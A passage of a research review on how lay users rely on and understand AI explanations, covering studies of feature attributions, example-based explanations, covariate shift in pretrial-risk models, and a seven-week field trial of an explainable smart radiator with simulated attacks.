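Expectations can also mislead, since people's intuitions about a subject are often false. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023; a different Chen) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI system's predictions. Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. Most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, so they weren't lay users in the full sense, but neither task needed specialist knowledge.

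Each person judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 with the AI's predictions. Eight of those predictions came with feature attributions from LIME. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately included more AI errors than usual, so the AI was right on only 10 of the 16 cases. The following counts of correct final answers combine the two tasks.

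| First answer | AI prediction | Correct at the end, with attributions | Correct at the end, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| All cases | | 130 of 208 (62.5%) | 148 of 208 (71%) |

With attributions, participants scored exactly what the AI would have scored alone, and hardly better than they had scored on their own. They often gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong. In eight of the 18 such cases with attributions, they said that their own intuition was weak and deferred to the AI. One participant, judging somebody in an unfamiliar occupation, studied an attribution for a long time for a reason to object, found none, remarked that it "doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and followed the AI.

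In six of the other ten cases, participants agreed with the explanation. In the remaining four, they accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

Wrong intuitions also did harm. In ten of the 35 cases where participants saw attributions with a correct prediction that contradicted their first answer, they still finished with the wrong answer. In another six cases, the participant and the AI were both right at first, but the participant switched to the wrong answer, mainly because they objected to something in the attribution, such as the exact weight of an input. Someone with no opinion about the weights would not have made this mistake. When the participant and the AI were both wrong, attributions almost never helped, because the participant had no correct expectation that the explanation could contradict.

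Examples did much better here. One person first thought a biography was a psychologist's, then noticed that it shared an organisation with one of the examples, realised that the organisation was involved in teaching, and changed the answer to "teacher". Examples can teach people about the subject in this way, but they also gave a simpler clue about whether the AI was right. In 23 cases, the AI had been wrong about both similar people, and it was wrong about the new person every time. Participants gave the right answer in 20 of those cases. Anybody can understand, without knowing what determines income, that a system which has just failed on two similar people may be failing again.

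This probably explains why examples helped in one study and seemed to help so little in the other. Ford and Keane's participants saw the training images behind the network's answer, but not a record of its mistakes on similar images. True answers for similar cases are a small track record, so they can reveal errors to a reader who has no expectations.

The numbers are small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. They also had no group that saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so some of the overreliance with attributions may have come simply from seeing a prediction. The comparison between attributions and examples is still fair.

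### Feeling that one understands

Psychological research suggests that readers who have no way to judge an explanation may not realize this. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of its mechanism, and noticed only when they tried to explain it. For other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films or how to carry out a procedure, ratings dropped less or not at all.

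Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read AI explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), they showed participants SHAP attributions for individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like display and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and tested another 107 online. In both settings, participants thought they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

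SHAP explanations seem well suited to producing this illusion. Each list of numbers is self-contained and adds up correctly, so a reader can follow every line and feel that she understands the model, when she has only seen how it behaves on a few cases. The letter to the loan applicant would have the same effect, and nobody would test her understanding afterwards.

The Kannada ratings may show something similar. Participants rated the explanations for the network's errors at 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness but spotted fewer than half of those errors. Ford and Keane suggest that people found explanations helpful when the task felt easy. That would account for the higher ratings of explanations for correct answers, but not for why explanations of Kannada errors were rated at least as highly as explanations of errors in a script people could read.

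The illusion also affects how to interpret Wang and Yin's result. They chose reoffending as the familiar subject because people said they knew more about it. Most people have read about crime and have opinions on it, and this kind of familiarity makes people overestimate what they know. The experiment therefore compares a subject on which people have expectations, accurate or not, with one on which they have few.

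### Unfamiliar subjects and hard ones

An unfamiliar subject usually differs from a familiar one in ways besides familiarity. Kannada digits may resemble one another more than ordinary digits do, or the network's mistakes on them may be subtler. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images using a standard measure of similarity and found no significant difference. This addresses the more obvious differences, but a measure of structural similarity may miss the small stroke that turns one digit into another. The reoffending and forest tasks differ even more, because they used different inputs, models and participants.

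Ford and Keane tested only people from English-speaking countries, who spotted 43% of the errors in the Kannada digits. A better design would also show the same digits to people who grew up with Kannada. If they spotted 77% of the errors, knowledge would be the likely cause of the difference. If they also spotted 43%, the digits were just hard.

No other group seems to have directly replicated either experiment, but *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) bears on the problem. It reanalysed two older studies, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging the sentiment of a text. The tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could improve on people's unaided performance. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about deception. Most people are bad at spotting deception in writing, so this is evidence against the rule that explanations help only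 those who already know the subject. It also shows how a result attributed to explanations can actually reflect how much room there was for improvement. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, to see what they are missing.

Knowing the domain doesn't guarantee that explanations will help either. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues studied predictive policing in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) and found that one form of explanation raised experts' trust without improving their decisions.

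*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues instead that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation. Domain knowledge may help with verification, but it isn't always sufficient, or even necessary (anyone can check a route through a maze by following it). The two accounts imply different results for the forester. She should do well on the forest task if people need an expectation to compare with the explanation, but she might do little better than anyone else if they need to verify the answer, because the explanation doesn't let her confirm which trees are there. Feature attribution's relative success on reoffending somewhat favours the expectation account, since nobody can verify a prediction about the next two years.

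The most direct way to separate the effects of knowledge and difficulty is to give people the knowledge and keep the task the same. Ford and Keane describe an experiment of this kind, published by Dikmen and Burns in 2022, in which people with no lending expertise chose investments with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some of them also received a short explanation of why each factor matters to the decision. This group made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported trusting it less. Less risky investments aren't always better, but both groups had the same task, so its difficulty can't explain the difference in their behavior.

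## Defendants unlike the training data: explanations when conditions change

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained models only on older defendants, then asked laypeople to make predictions about older and younger ones with the models' help. The study varied the cases, whereas the experiments on digits and forests varied what people knew about a subject.

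The researchers had some reason to expect that people with a model's help would do well on the younger defendants. Most earlier experiments had used a random split of one dataset, where a model does best, and people with a model's help had seldom done better than the model alone. But people also know about young adults from outside the dataset, so they might notice when a pattern from older defendants doesn't fit a 19-year-old.

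### The same rule, different people

Under covariate shift, the mix of a model's inputs, or covariates, changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same (P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not). This happens if a bank starts to get poorer applicants, but a given income and payment record still imply the same chance of repaying. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) notes that many methods for carrying a statistical result from one population to another assume shifts of this kind. Groh (2022) lists covariate shift as one type of distribution shift and concept shift, in which the relation itself changes, as another. For example, a recession may make the same salary less secure.

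Covariate shift sounds harmless, since the rule hasn't changed. The trouble is that a model learns only an approximation of the rule, fitted to the cases in its data. Suppose that the risk of missing a court date is 40% at every age up to 25 and then falls by one point a year, reaching 15% at 50. (These numbers are invented.) A straight line fitted to defendants aged 25 to 50 will be exactly right for all of them:

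risk in % = 65 − age

For an 18-year-old, the line gives 47%, which is seven points too high. Nothing in the data showed that the actual trend flattens below age 25.

An ordinary explanation doesn't show this either. If the average age in the training data is 35, the average forecast is 30%. SHAP then gives the 18-year-old's age an attribution of −1 × (18 − 35) = +17, and a 26-year-old's age +9. Both explanations add up correctly: 30 + 17 = 47 and 30 + 9 = 39. But the first forecast is wrong and the second is correct, and the only visible difference is that the first explanation has a larger attribution for age. SHAP calculates that attribution from the weight, the defendant's age and the average age, and a dataset with many 18-year-olds could have the same average age as a dataset with none.

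LIME and counterfactuals have the same gap, because the model returns a number for any case, however unlike the training data it is. Example-based explanations are a partial exception. The most similar defendants in the data would all be 25 or older, and a reader who saw their ages might wonder why. Like the loan applicant, a single defendant can't use the bank's detector.

A confidence score can make things worse if the program bases it on how far a defendant's predicted risk is from the court's threshold. If the court treats a risk above 35% as high, the 18-year-old is 12 points above the threshold and the 26-year-old is four points above it. The program would therefore report more confidence in its forecast for the 18-year-old, which is the wrong one.

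### Training on the old, testing on the young

Liu and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, participants used US Department of Justice records of 40,551 defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 to predict whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release by missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial. In the second, they predicted who would reoffend within two years, using COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of 7,214 defendants. Both datasets gave seven facts about each person, including age, race, sex and criminal record. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

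For the release task, the training data contained only defendants aged 25 or over, so younger ones were out-of-distribution. The cut-off was age 26 for COMPAS and 281 characters for the biographies, with shorter biographies left out of training. Splitting people by age produces covariate shift almost by definition, because age is one of the model's inputs. Liu and colleagues also balanced the outcomes in the test cases, which slightly changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. They chose the cut-offs that reduced the model's accuracy the most, so their figures don't show how far accuracy would fall in an actual court.

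For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and divided them into six groups of 216. One group worked without help. Two groups saw explanations only while practising on five or six training cases. The other three also saw the model's predictions, with explanations, when they judged the test cases. Everyone judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution test cases.

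The static explanation used colours to show which inputs pushed the prediction up or down, or highlighted the ten most important words in a biography. In the interactive version, people could also move a slider to make a defendant older, change the type of offence or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. All the models were linear, which ought to make them relatively easy to explain.

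The table shows how often unaided people and models working alone were right. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and about 20% on the third.

| | In-distribution: people | In-distribution: model | Out-of-distribution: people | Out-of-distribution: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
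| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

### Why the gap shrank

On in-distribution cases, every group did significantly worse than the model on every task. On out-of-distribution cases, the gap was smaller for nearly every group. Some groups in the two defendant tasks scored slightly above the model, but never significantly. On short biographies, all groups still did worse than the model.

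The explanations can account for little of this narrowing, because the gap also shrank for people who received no help. On the release task, unaided participants went from 7.5 points behind the model to 0.9 points ahead because their accuracy fell less on younger defendants, by 5.0 points compared with the model's 13.4. Both ended up not far above chance. Unaided participants improved only on the biographies, where they were 4.9 points more accurate on the shorter texts.

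Explanations didn't help people use the model better on the defendant tasks, where accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of the six groups, whether the defendants were older or younger. On the biographies, people who saw predictions with explanations generally did better than those who saw neither. No group saw predictions alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

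More encouragingly, all six groups on the release task agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones, as did three of the six on COMPAS. This looks like the human contribution that Liu and colleagues had hoped for. They suggest that people are better at recognising obvious mistakes on out-of-distribution cases.

Half of those groups, however, never saw a prediction for the cases they judged, so their "agreement" means only that they gave the same answer as the model. Their judgements diverged from the model's on younger defendants, but they can't have been rejecting incorrect predictions they hadn't seen. On the release task, most groups also agreed less with *correct* predictions about younger defendants, so part of the change was a general drop in agreement.

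Seeing the predictions weakened the advantage. Among younger defendants in the release task, people who saw predictions and explanations agreed with the model's errors significantly more often than people who worked without help. The group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with errors most often. On these cases, laypeople working alone judged about as well as the model, and seeing its predictions and explanations led them towards its mistakes.

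With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more on short texts than on long ones, although the model was less accurate on the short ones. Liu and colleagues think longer texts made participants more confident in their own answers, so they overruled correct predictions more often. If so, people were responding to how hard a case felt to them, which may not match how unusual it was for the model.

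### What people did with the sliders

Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate or less likely to accept the model's errors. But in both defendant tasks, though not in the biography task, participants were more likely to call the model's help useful when they could experiment with it. The defendant results fit the illusion of understanding that Chromik and colleagues found with SHAP.

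Afterwards, participants in the defendant tasks named the three facts that had most influenced their predictions. On the release task, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than the others, and previous convictions less often. On COMPAS, they named race and sex more often and the seriousness of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues worry that the sliders reinforced existing biases. Race and age were among the three inputs most closely correlated with reoffending in COMPAS, so attention to them could have improved accuracy there, but few people would accept race as a reason for keeping someone in jail. The researchers included race to see how people would use it, and say that a model for real use should leave it out.

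Age is a particularly bad input to explore in this experiment. A participant who moves the slider from 30 to 20 gets the model's prediction for an age that was missing from its training data. The screen shows this prediction like any other, so she may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The questionnaire doesn't show how many people did this. The finding about important inputs was also exploratory.

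In a pilot study, 15 students and other adults thought aloud while using the interface. Some used the interactive controls only when prompted, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". Several rejected predictions because the reasons went against their intuitions. The model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would *comply* with the terms of release, and one participant thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing grave charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. A defence lawyer might have thought of this reason, but the explanation gave only the direction of the effect.

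The participants were not judges, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judges might do better. This is less of a problem here, because this report is about people without legal training. The sharp boundary at 25 is a more serious limit. In practice, cases become unusual gradually and on many inputs at once, which could make them harder to notice.

### What a perfect warning would be worth

The screen did not show how closely a defendant resembled the training data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), a concurrent study, examined reliance under covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues describe it as dealing with people who are aware of the shift. Making users aware of the shift seems an obvious remedy, and Liu and colleagues recommend software that detects out-of-distribution cases and tells the user how similar a case is to the training data.

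The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a perfect warning about unfamiliar cases would help. A user who judged equal numbers of older and younger defendants on the release task would be right 61.7% of the time if she always followed the model. If the warning let her follow the model for the older defendants and decide for herself about the younger ones, her accuracy would be 62.15%, less than half a percentage point higher. On COMPAS, the same policy would lower accuracy from 60.8% to 60.0%, and on the biographies from about 80% to 76%, because unaided people did worse than the model even on the cases where it was least accurate.

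So a warning helps mainly when the user has something better to rely on than her own guess. This may be true of health apps, because a user who learns that a result is unreliable can see a doctor. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that health models failed on data unlike their training data, and that existing detectors could distinguish the two kinds of data with high accuracy. In its online study, potential users trusted results with a high confidence score and held back from medical decisions when the score was low. That is the right response if the scores are accurate, though what people say in a survey is weaker evidence than what they do when they are ill.

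Other displays of uncertainty have had the opposite effect. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) showed people the full range of possible values under a model and how likely each one was. This brought their answers closer to the model's prediction, regardless of the distribution's shape or width, though people should rely on a prediction less when the range is wide. The effect may also depend on expertise in machine learning and in the subject, so a display that works for statisticians could mislead other people.

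*Warnings and Endorsements*, a more recent study of people who work with AI when some cases are outliers, reports a behavioural bias and a simple educational remedy for it. Its advice is for managers, who can teach employees who will use a system every day. A bank has no such chance to teach an applicant who gets one letter.

### A percentage from the wrong population

Without a warning about the individual case, a lay user may judge a prediction by the model's overall accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested in large randomised experiments whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on the accuracy its developers state. They asked people how much they trusted the model and counted how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed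 affected trust, but the stated accuracy had less effect once people had seen how the model performed.

Using an accuracy figure is reasonable if it describes the cases at hand. In the release task, a developer who tested the model in the usual way would report an accuracy of about 68%. That figure would be correct for defendants over 25 but 13 points too high for the rest. People can correct this by observation only if they find out whether the predictions came true, and usually they don't, or not for years.

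Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, they rely on it more if it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure of the answer. This is a fair test of the model on those cases. But people probably feel surest about ordinary cases, which are also the most likely to appear in the training data, so a good record on them may lead people to trust the model on cases where it is much weaker.

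### Lessons and practice

Another approach is to teach people how models fail. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, examined how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on models. A lesson could explain that models tend to be less accurate on cases unlike their training data. To apply it, a user would still have to know which cases those are, and she has never seen the training data.

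He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried practice instead of lessons. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the same kind of task on which explanations had helped people in an older study described earlier. A language model classified each review, and LIME highlighted ten words as the explanation. Participants judged ten reviews, then eight practice reviews, then another ten.

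Three groups used eight practice reviews as a debugging exercise. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, said whether the model's verdict was right, and then learned the answer and which highlights they had missed. One group saw the model's successes first, one saw its failures first, and one saw them mixed. A fourth group judged the same reviews without feedback.

The exercise did not help. In the debugging groups, accuracy fell from 67% before the exercise to 63% after. When participants were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to the model's answer 38% of the time before and 30% after. They also became slightly worse at keeping a correct answer when the model was wrong (64% before, 61% after). So people relied less on the model without getting better at choosing when to rely on it.

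He and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's mistakes early made people less willing to rely on it. The model was right about 80% of the reviews in the main task but only half of those in the exercise, so the exercise made it look less accurate than it was. Participants had underestimated its accuracy from the start, putting it at about six out of ten both before and after. The exercise may not have caused the decline in reliance, since the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, one of which did no debugging.

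All the reviews came from the model's own dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether practice prepares people for a shift. The release task suggests that general distrust would do less harm after a shift. A user who rejects 25 of 100 predictions at random ends up with about nine fewer correct answers when the model is right 68.4% of the time, but only two or three fewer when it is right 55% of the time.

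### Teaching the difference between two explanations

People who have understood one explanation may apply it in a situation where it no longer holds. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, try to prevent this by explaining what changes. In one of their examples, a model of house prices adds $63,000 for every thousand square feet of living area in small houses and $240,000 in large ones. A user who has learned the first rate only needs to remember to add $177,000 to it for large houses.

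The general method works on a list of weights, one for each input. If **w** is the list for the original domain, the list for the new one is

**w**′ = A**w** + **b**

where **b** adds something to each weight and A multiplies or recombines them. The house example needs only **b**. To move from one prediction to another, such as from heart disease to diabetes, the method multiplies each weight by its own factor. Body mass index might keep its weight while chest pain loses some, because chest pain is a stronger sign of heart disease. To move between different sets of inputs, say from height and weight to body mass index, the method recombines the weights. The software looks for a version with few changes, so that people have less to remember.

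Wang and colleagues tested this in two experiments on health risks and air pollution, one with a change of prediction and one with a change of inputs. The method gave people a better understanding of the second domain than explaining only one domain or explaining both separately. They predicted the model's decisions more accurately, remembered the weights better and could say how the two explanations differed, but the method took more mental effort. The intended users know the subject's terms and are comfortable with numbers but know little about AI, so they have more domain knowledge than many lay users.

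The experiments left out the kind of change Liu and colleagues studied, in which the prediction and the inputs stay the same but the people are different. Wang and colleagues refer readers to *Incremental XAI*, earlier work by Bo and colleagues, for that kind of change. They also measure success by how well people understand the model, so their method can't reveal that the model is wrong. In the court example, the line fitted to defendants aged 25 to 50 has the same weight for age at 18 as at 40. A user given a transferable explanation would learn, correctly, that nothing in the model changes for younger defendants, and she would then accept a forecast that is seven points too high.

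## Smart heating in ten homes: a seven-week trial with lay users

In the experiments on digits, forests and defendants, people read explanations because the task put them on the screen, but at home people can ignore them. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 18 people in ten English households who lived with a self-adjusting radiator for seven weeks in early 2023. Studies of this kind are rare. The paper cites a survey of 220 user studies of explainable AI from 2012 to 2022. Of these, 27 were purely qualitative, and only eight of those included lay users.

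Heating is an easier subject for lay users than lending or forestry, because the right temperature depends on what the people in the room want and are willing to pay for, and they know this best. They know less about energy tariffs, which mattered in the trial.

### Two numbers and a straight line

The researchers built Squid, a system made up of a motorised valve for one radiator and a web app on a tablet. It imitated a feature of commercial smart thermostats, which learn what temperatures a household likes and set them automatically. Squid was meant for tariffs whose price changes every half hour, so that it could turn the heating down when energy was expensive.

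Its model is a glass box with two numbers in it. The "preferred temperature" is what the household would choose if energy were free, and the "price sensitivity" is how many degrees it would give up for each extra penny. A new profile starts with the formula

target in °C = 22 − 0.245 × price in pence per kilowatt-hour

At 12.5p, the average price in the trial, this gives 18.9 °C. At 30p it gives about 14.7 °C. The valve accepts only half-degree steps between 7 and 30 °C, so Squid would set it to 19 °C and 14.5 °C respectively.

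Squid learns whenever somebody changes the temperature by hand. It keeps the chosen temperature for an hour, updates its estimates of the household's preferred temperature and price sensitivity, and then resumes automatic control. The method is Bayesian linear regression, which starts from a guess with a stated uncertainty and moves the guess towards each new observation. Suppose the price is 30p and someone finds 14.5 °C too cold and raises it to 20 °C. With McAreavey and colleagues' starting values, the price sensitivity falls from 0.245 to about 0.116 and the preferred temperature barely moves. The next time the price reaches 30p, Squid will set 18.5 °C rather than 20 °C, because it treats one choice as imperfect evidence of what the household wants.

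Each household had five of these models, labelled nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends, and could edit the weekly schedule that switched between them.

LIME and SHAP would be pointless here, since they would attribute every prediction to the model's only input. The researchers instead displayed the model itself in charts, a gauge and a written log. They reasoned that if lay users couldn't understand a model this simple, they were unlikely to do better with an opaque model and a post-hoc explanation.

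### A true explanation of a false price

A household can understand this model perfectly and still end up cold if the price it receives is wrong. In the second half of the trial, the researchers tripled the prices in the app for hours at a time to simulate an attack. The table shows the calculated effect on a new profile.

| Real price | Target | Tripled price | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 19.5 °C | 30p | 14.5 °C |
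| 12.5p | 19 °C | 37.5p | 13 °C |
| 20p | 17 °C | 60p | 7.5 °C |
| 30p | 14.5 °C | 90p | 7 °C |

In the top row, the log would record that Squid chose 14.5 °C because the price was 30p. That accurately describes what the model did, but the household would see the same entry on a day when energy really cost 30p. The charts of the model would also be unchanged, because the attack doesn't alter the model. As with the forecasts for younger defendants, the explanation can't show this error.

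A person who knew that the tariff was capped at 35p could still spot the false price in the other three rows, because the supplier could never have charged it. This is a small piece of domain knowledge, but a sense of one's own comfort cannot replace it.

### Three weeks of ordinary use

The first three weeks of the trial had no attacks (two weeks for one household). The researchers gave each household half an hour of training, emailed four one-minute videos and called every week. Participants then ranked six parts of the app from most used (6) to least used (1). Five couples ranked them together and eight people ranked them alone.

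| Part of the app | What it contained | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Side panel | Temperature, price and manual controls | 6.00 |
| Schedule | Weekly timetable for the five models | 4.08 |
| Profiles page | The two learned numbers, a chart of temperature against price, and a reset button | 3.15 |
| Timeslot chart | Coming prices and target temperatures | 2.31 |
| Notifications | A log of every change | 2.15 |
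| Detailed model charts | Four interactive charts of how the model had changed | 1.46 |

People mostly used the parts of the app that let them do something. The profiles page, which had a reset button, ranked well above the detailed charts, which had no controls and took one more tap to reach. Some people may still have opened the charts, and people may misremember what they used. The app's records of page visits would have shown which pages people opened, but the researchers accidentally contaminated those records and left them out.

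Participants gave several reasons for avoiding the charts. Barış, a civil engineer (all names are pseudonyms), liked AI because it made life easier and thought "four graphs for a radiator" was too much. Ender, who ran a start-up, compared Squid with his robot vacuum cleaner. When he finds its bin full, he knows the machine has worked and doesn't need a graph. Kevin didn't want to know how the system worked as long as he was comfortable. Isaad saw no point in information that didn't lead to an action. Several people never watched the videos.

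The tablet was part of the problem. The researchers had designed the four charts for larger screens, and they no longer fitted on one page at 8.7 inches. Maya pointed out that people also had little reason to care when only one radiator was involved.

On the other hand, these participants should have been more likely than most people to use the charts. The researchers had hoped to recruit 20 households from social housing, but failed and found nine of the final ten through personal networks. All the households were middle class, and all but one of the participants had been to college or university. They included academics, managers and an engineer, and they were confident with technology. The researchers also rang them every week. If these people seldom looked at the charts, the average thermostat buyer probably wouldn't look at them often either.

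### Reading the charts one at a time

Participants understood much of what they did look at. Most could explain the sloping line on the profiles page, and many liked a chart that plotted the day's prices next to the day's target temperatures. Simone, a primary school teacher, said the chart showed her how the AI lowered the temperature when the price rose.

The displays of uncertainty were the least successful. One chart drew a shaded band around the line, and a wider band meant that Squid's estimate of the household's preferences was less certain. Barış took the band for "safety zones". Maya, who lived with him, read it as their comfort zone, running from the minimum to the maximum they wanted. On her reading, a wide band would mean that the couple accepted a wide range of temperatures, when it actually meant that Squid's estimate was very uncertain. A note beside the chart gave the correct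 meaning. Mara understood the band and found it useful, and Naadir was surprised that it was nearly ten degrees wide.

People also failed to connect one display with another. Two of the four detailed charts were nearly the same as charts elsewhere in the app, and nobody noticed. Nobody remarked that the two numbers on the profiles page describe the line below them, either. The preferred temperature is the height where the line starts, and the price sensitivity is how steeply it falls.

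Simone and Sam both wondered how Squid could know what temperature they would want if energy were free, since it never had been. Simone always picked 19 °C, yet the app displayed a preferred temperature of twenty-something. At the average price of 12.5p, the starting formula already predicts 18.9 °C for a new profile, so choosing 19 °C at that price confirms the prediction and barely changes the initial estimate of 22 °C for free energy. The figure Simone saw may have been mostly the researchers' initial guess, labelled as her preference. Users could find that guess by stepping back through the detailed charts, but they would have had to know to look for it.

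Wiola and Naadir found a fault in the model itself. They didn't want the temperature to fall in a straight line. Naadir thought it should follow a curve or stop at a minimum, which makes sense because few people would accept 7 °C at any price. They needed no training in AI to see this, because they could compare the chart with how they wanted their kitchen to feel. Explanations are supposed to work this way when the knowledge assumption holds.

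### What people thought it was learning

Most encouragingly, McAreavey and colleagues found no participant who was wrong about the more basic question of what Squid learned from. They compare this with SmartThermo, the earlier system they took Squid's model from.

In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) tested SmartThermo in 30 British homes for four weeks in 2015. Ten homes had a manual version and 20 had one of two versions that learned. Most people with a learning version understood that it matched temperatures to prices. But some thought it copied their habits by time of day, so that turning up the heating every evening would teach it to do the same. Three others had never thought about what it was learning, and nobody seemed interested in how it calculated a temperature.

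Technical knowledge didn't prevent the mistake. Two doctoral students in computer science made it, while an antiques dealer gave an accurate account. The students had a version that kept each manual change for an hour and learned in the background. The dealer's version updated its model immediately and used it to set the temperature, so she could see that pressing a button changed what the thermostat had learned. Alan and colleagues suggest that seeing the results of learning directly may help people understand it.

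Squid copied the version with the hour's delay, which makes its better result more surprising. It isn't clear what caused that result. Squid added several charts and the log, but it also gave the times of day their own labelled models, which may have kept users from thinking that each model was learning a timetable. The initial training also covered how the algorithm worked, and no group received the same training without the charts.

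*In pursuit of thermal comfort* (Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) gives a less flattering picture of the same three weeks, and includes a household that didn't finish the trial. It reports that people could describe the learning and still not see how their own actions affected it. Sam tried target temperatures as far apart as 7 and 18 °C, then worried that Squid was unstable. Some participants controlled the temperature so closely that Squid was little more than a manual control, but still talked about the AI as a partner in a negotiation. In the interviews with McAreavey and colleagues, Theo said that in the moment you don't register that a change will apply later. Squid's button for confirming a change was labelled "Save", while SmartThermo's was labelled "Save & Learn", and McAreavey and colleagues think in hindsight that the longer label might have helped.

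A deeper problem, which no chart could have fixed, was the model's assumption that people want a cooler room when energy costs more. Of the 12 main users that Vasalou and colleagues studied, only three adjusted their choices to the price. Two of those three soon went back to the household's usual temperature or to heating the room according to who was in it. McAreavey and colleagues found no statistically significant link between price and chosen temperature in any user's records.

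The simulated prices may explain this. The app showed prices from 2019 because the energy crisis had pushed real half-hourly tariffs up against their cap, and nobody in the trial paid the prices shown. Klara said she had completely forgotten about the price. SmartThermo's prices were historical too, but each household in that study had a budget of £100 for heating and kept whatever was left. A later analysis found a significant link between price and temperature for a fifth of SmartThermo's users. The Squid trial can therefore show how people interpret a model of their preferences, but it provides little evidence about whether they would study the model harder with their own money at stake.

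### Whether people need to look

Other field research suggests that interest in a learning thermostat tends to fade. Alan and colleagues describe Yang and Newman's study of 23 people with a commercial smart thermostat. The thermostat's poor automatic decisions frustrated users and could lead them to abandon it. In a follow-up, people interacted with the thermostat less over time and missed chances to save energy.

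Ender's preference for results over graphs is easier to defend when the automation works. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2025), Blonz, Palmer and colleagues encouraged a random selection of households to switch on a feature of their existing thermostats that responds to electricity prices. The feature cut air conditioning use during the most expensive part of the afternoon. The study used real prices to test whether automation complements economic incentives, so it is evidence about the feature's benefits and not about explanations. But households can evidently get some of those benefits without studying a chart.

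Newer research on explanations in daily use has also studied experts. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a development team for 18 months, until three clinicians tested the team's image recognition system at a hospital. Unlike Kevin with his radiator, clinicians have a professional duty to question a result.

Explanations may be more useful to people when something goes wrong. In the first phase, Isaad and Sam said they would check the log if Squid malfunctioned. The second phase tested this.

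### Six attacks in four weeks

Each household went through six simulated attacks, two of each of three kinds, at times when its members had said they were usually at home. Every attack made the room colder.

- In a simple attack, the researchers entered 40 false temperature changes in 20 minutes, alternating between 7.5 and 10 °C. The changes appeared in the log as if a member of the household had made them.
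- In a concealed attack, they spread the same 40 changes over an hour and hid them from the log and the charts. The damage to the model remained visible.
- In a price attack, they tripled the price for five hours in all the homes at once.

Participants knew that attacks were coming. They had another half-hour of training, including a live demonstration of a simple attack, and the researchers showed them how to look through the log and reset the affected model. Each correct diagnosis earned the household a £10 voucher. These conditions are much more favourable than those of a real attack, which would come without warning, training or reward.

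The first two kinds of attack leave a false model behind. If a new profile receives the 40 changes at a price of 12.5p, its formula becomes roughly

target in °C = 18.6 − 0.76 × price

The target falls from 19 to 9 °C at the average price, and to the valve's minimum of 7 °C above about 15p. This continues until someone resets the profile or retrains it with many manual changes.

All the participants said that simple attacks were the easiest to detect and price attacks by far the hardest. McAreavey and colleagues do not report how many attacks each household detected or how many false alarms it raised. Their evidence is what participants said in interviews about how they had looked for attacks.

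### The log

The log had been near the bottom of the first ranking, but it became the main diagnostic tool, and many participants said it was the part of the app they used most. The profiles page also moved up, while the detailed charts stayed last. Only Maya used the charts more than before, and she didn't say they had helped her find an attack.

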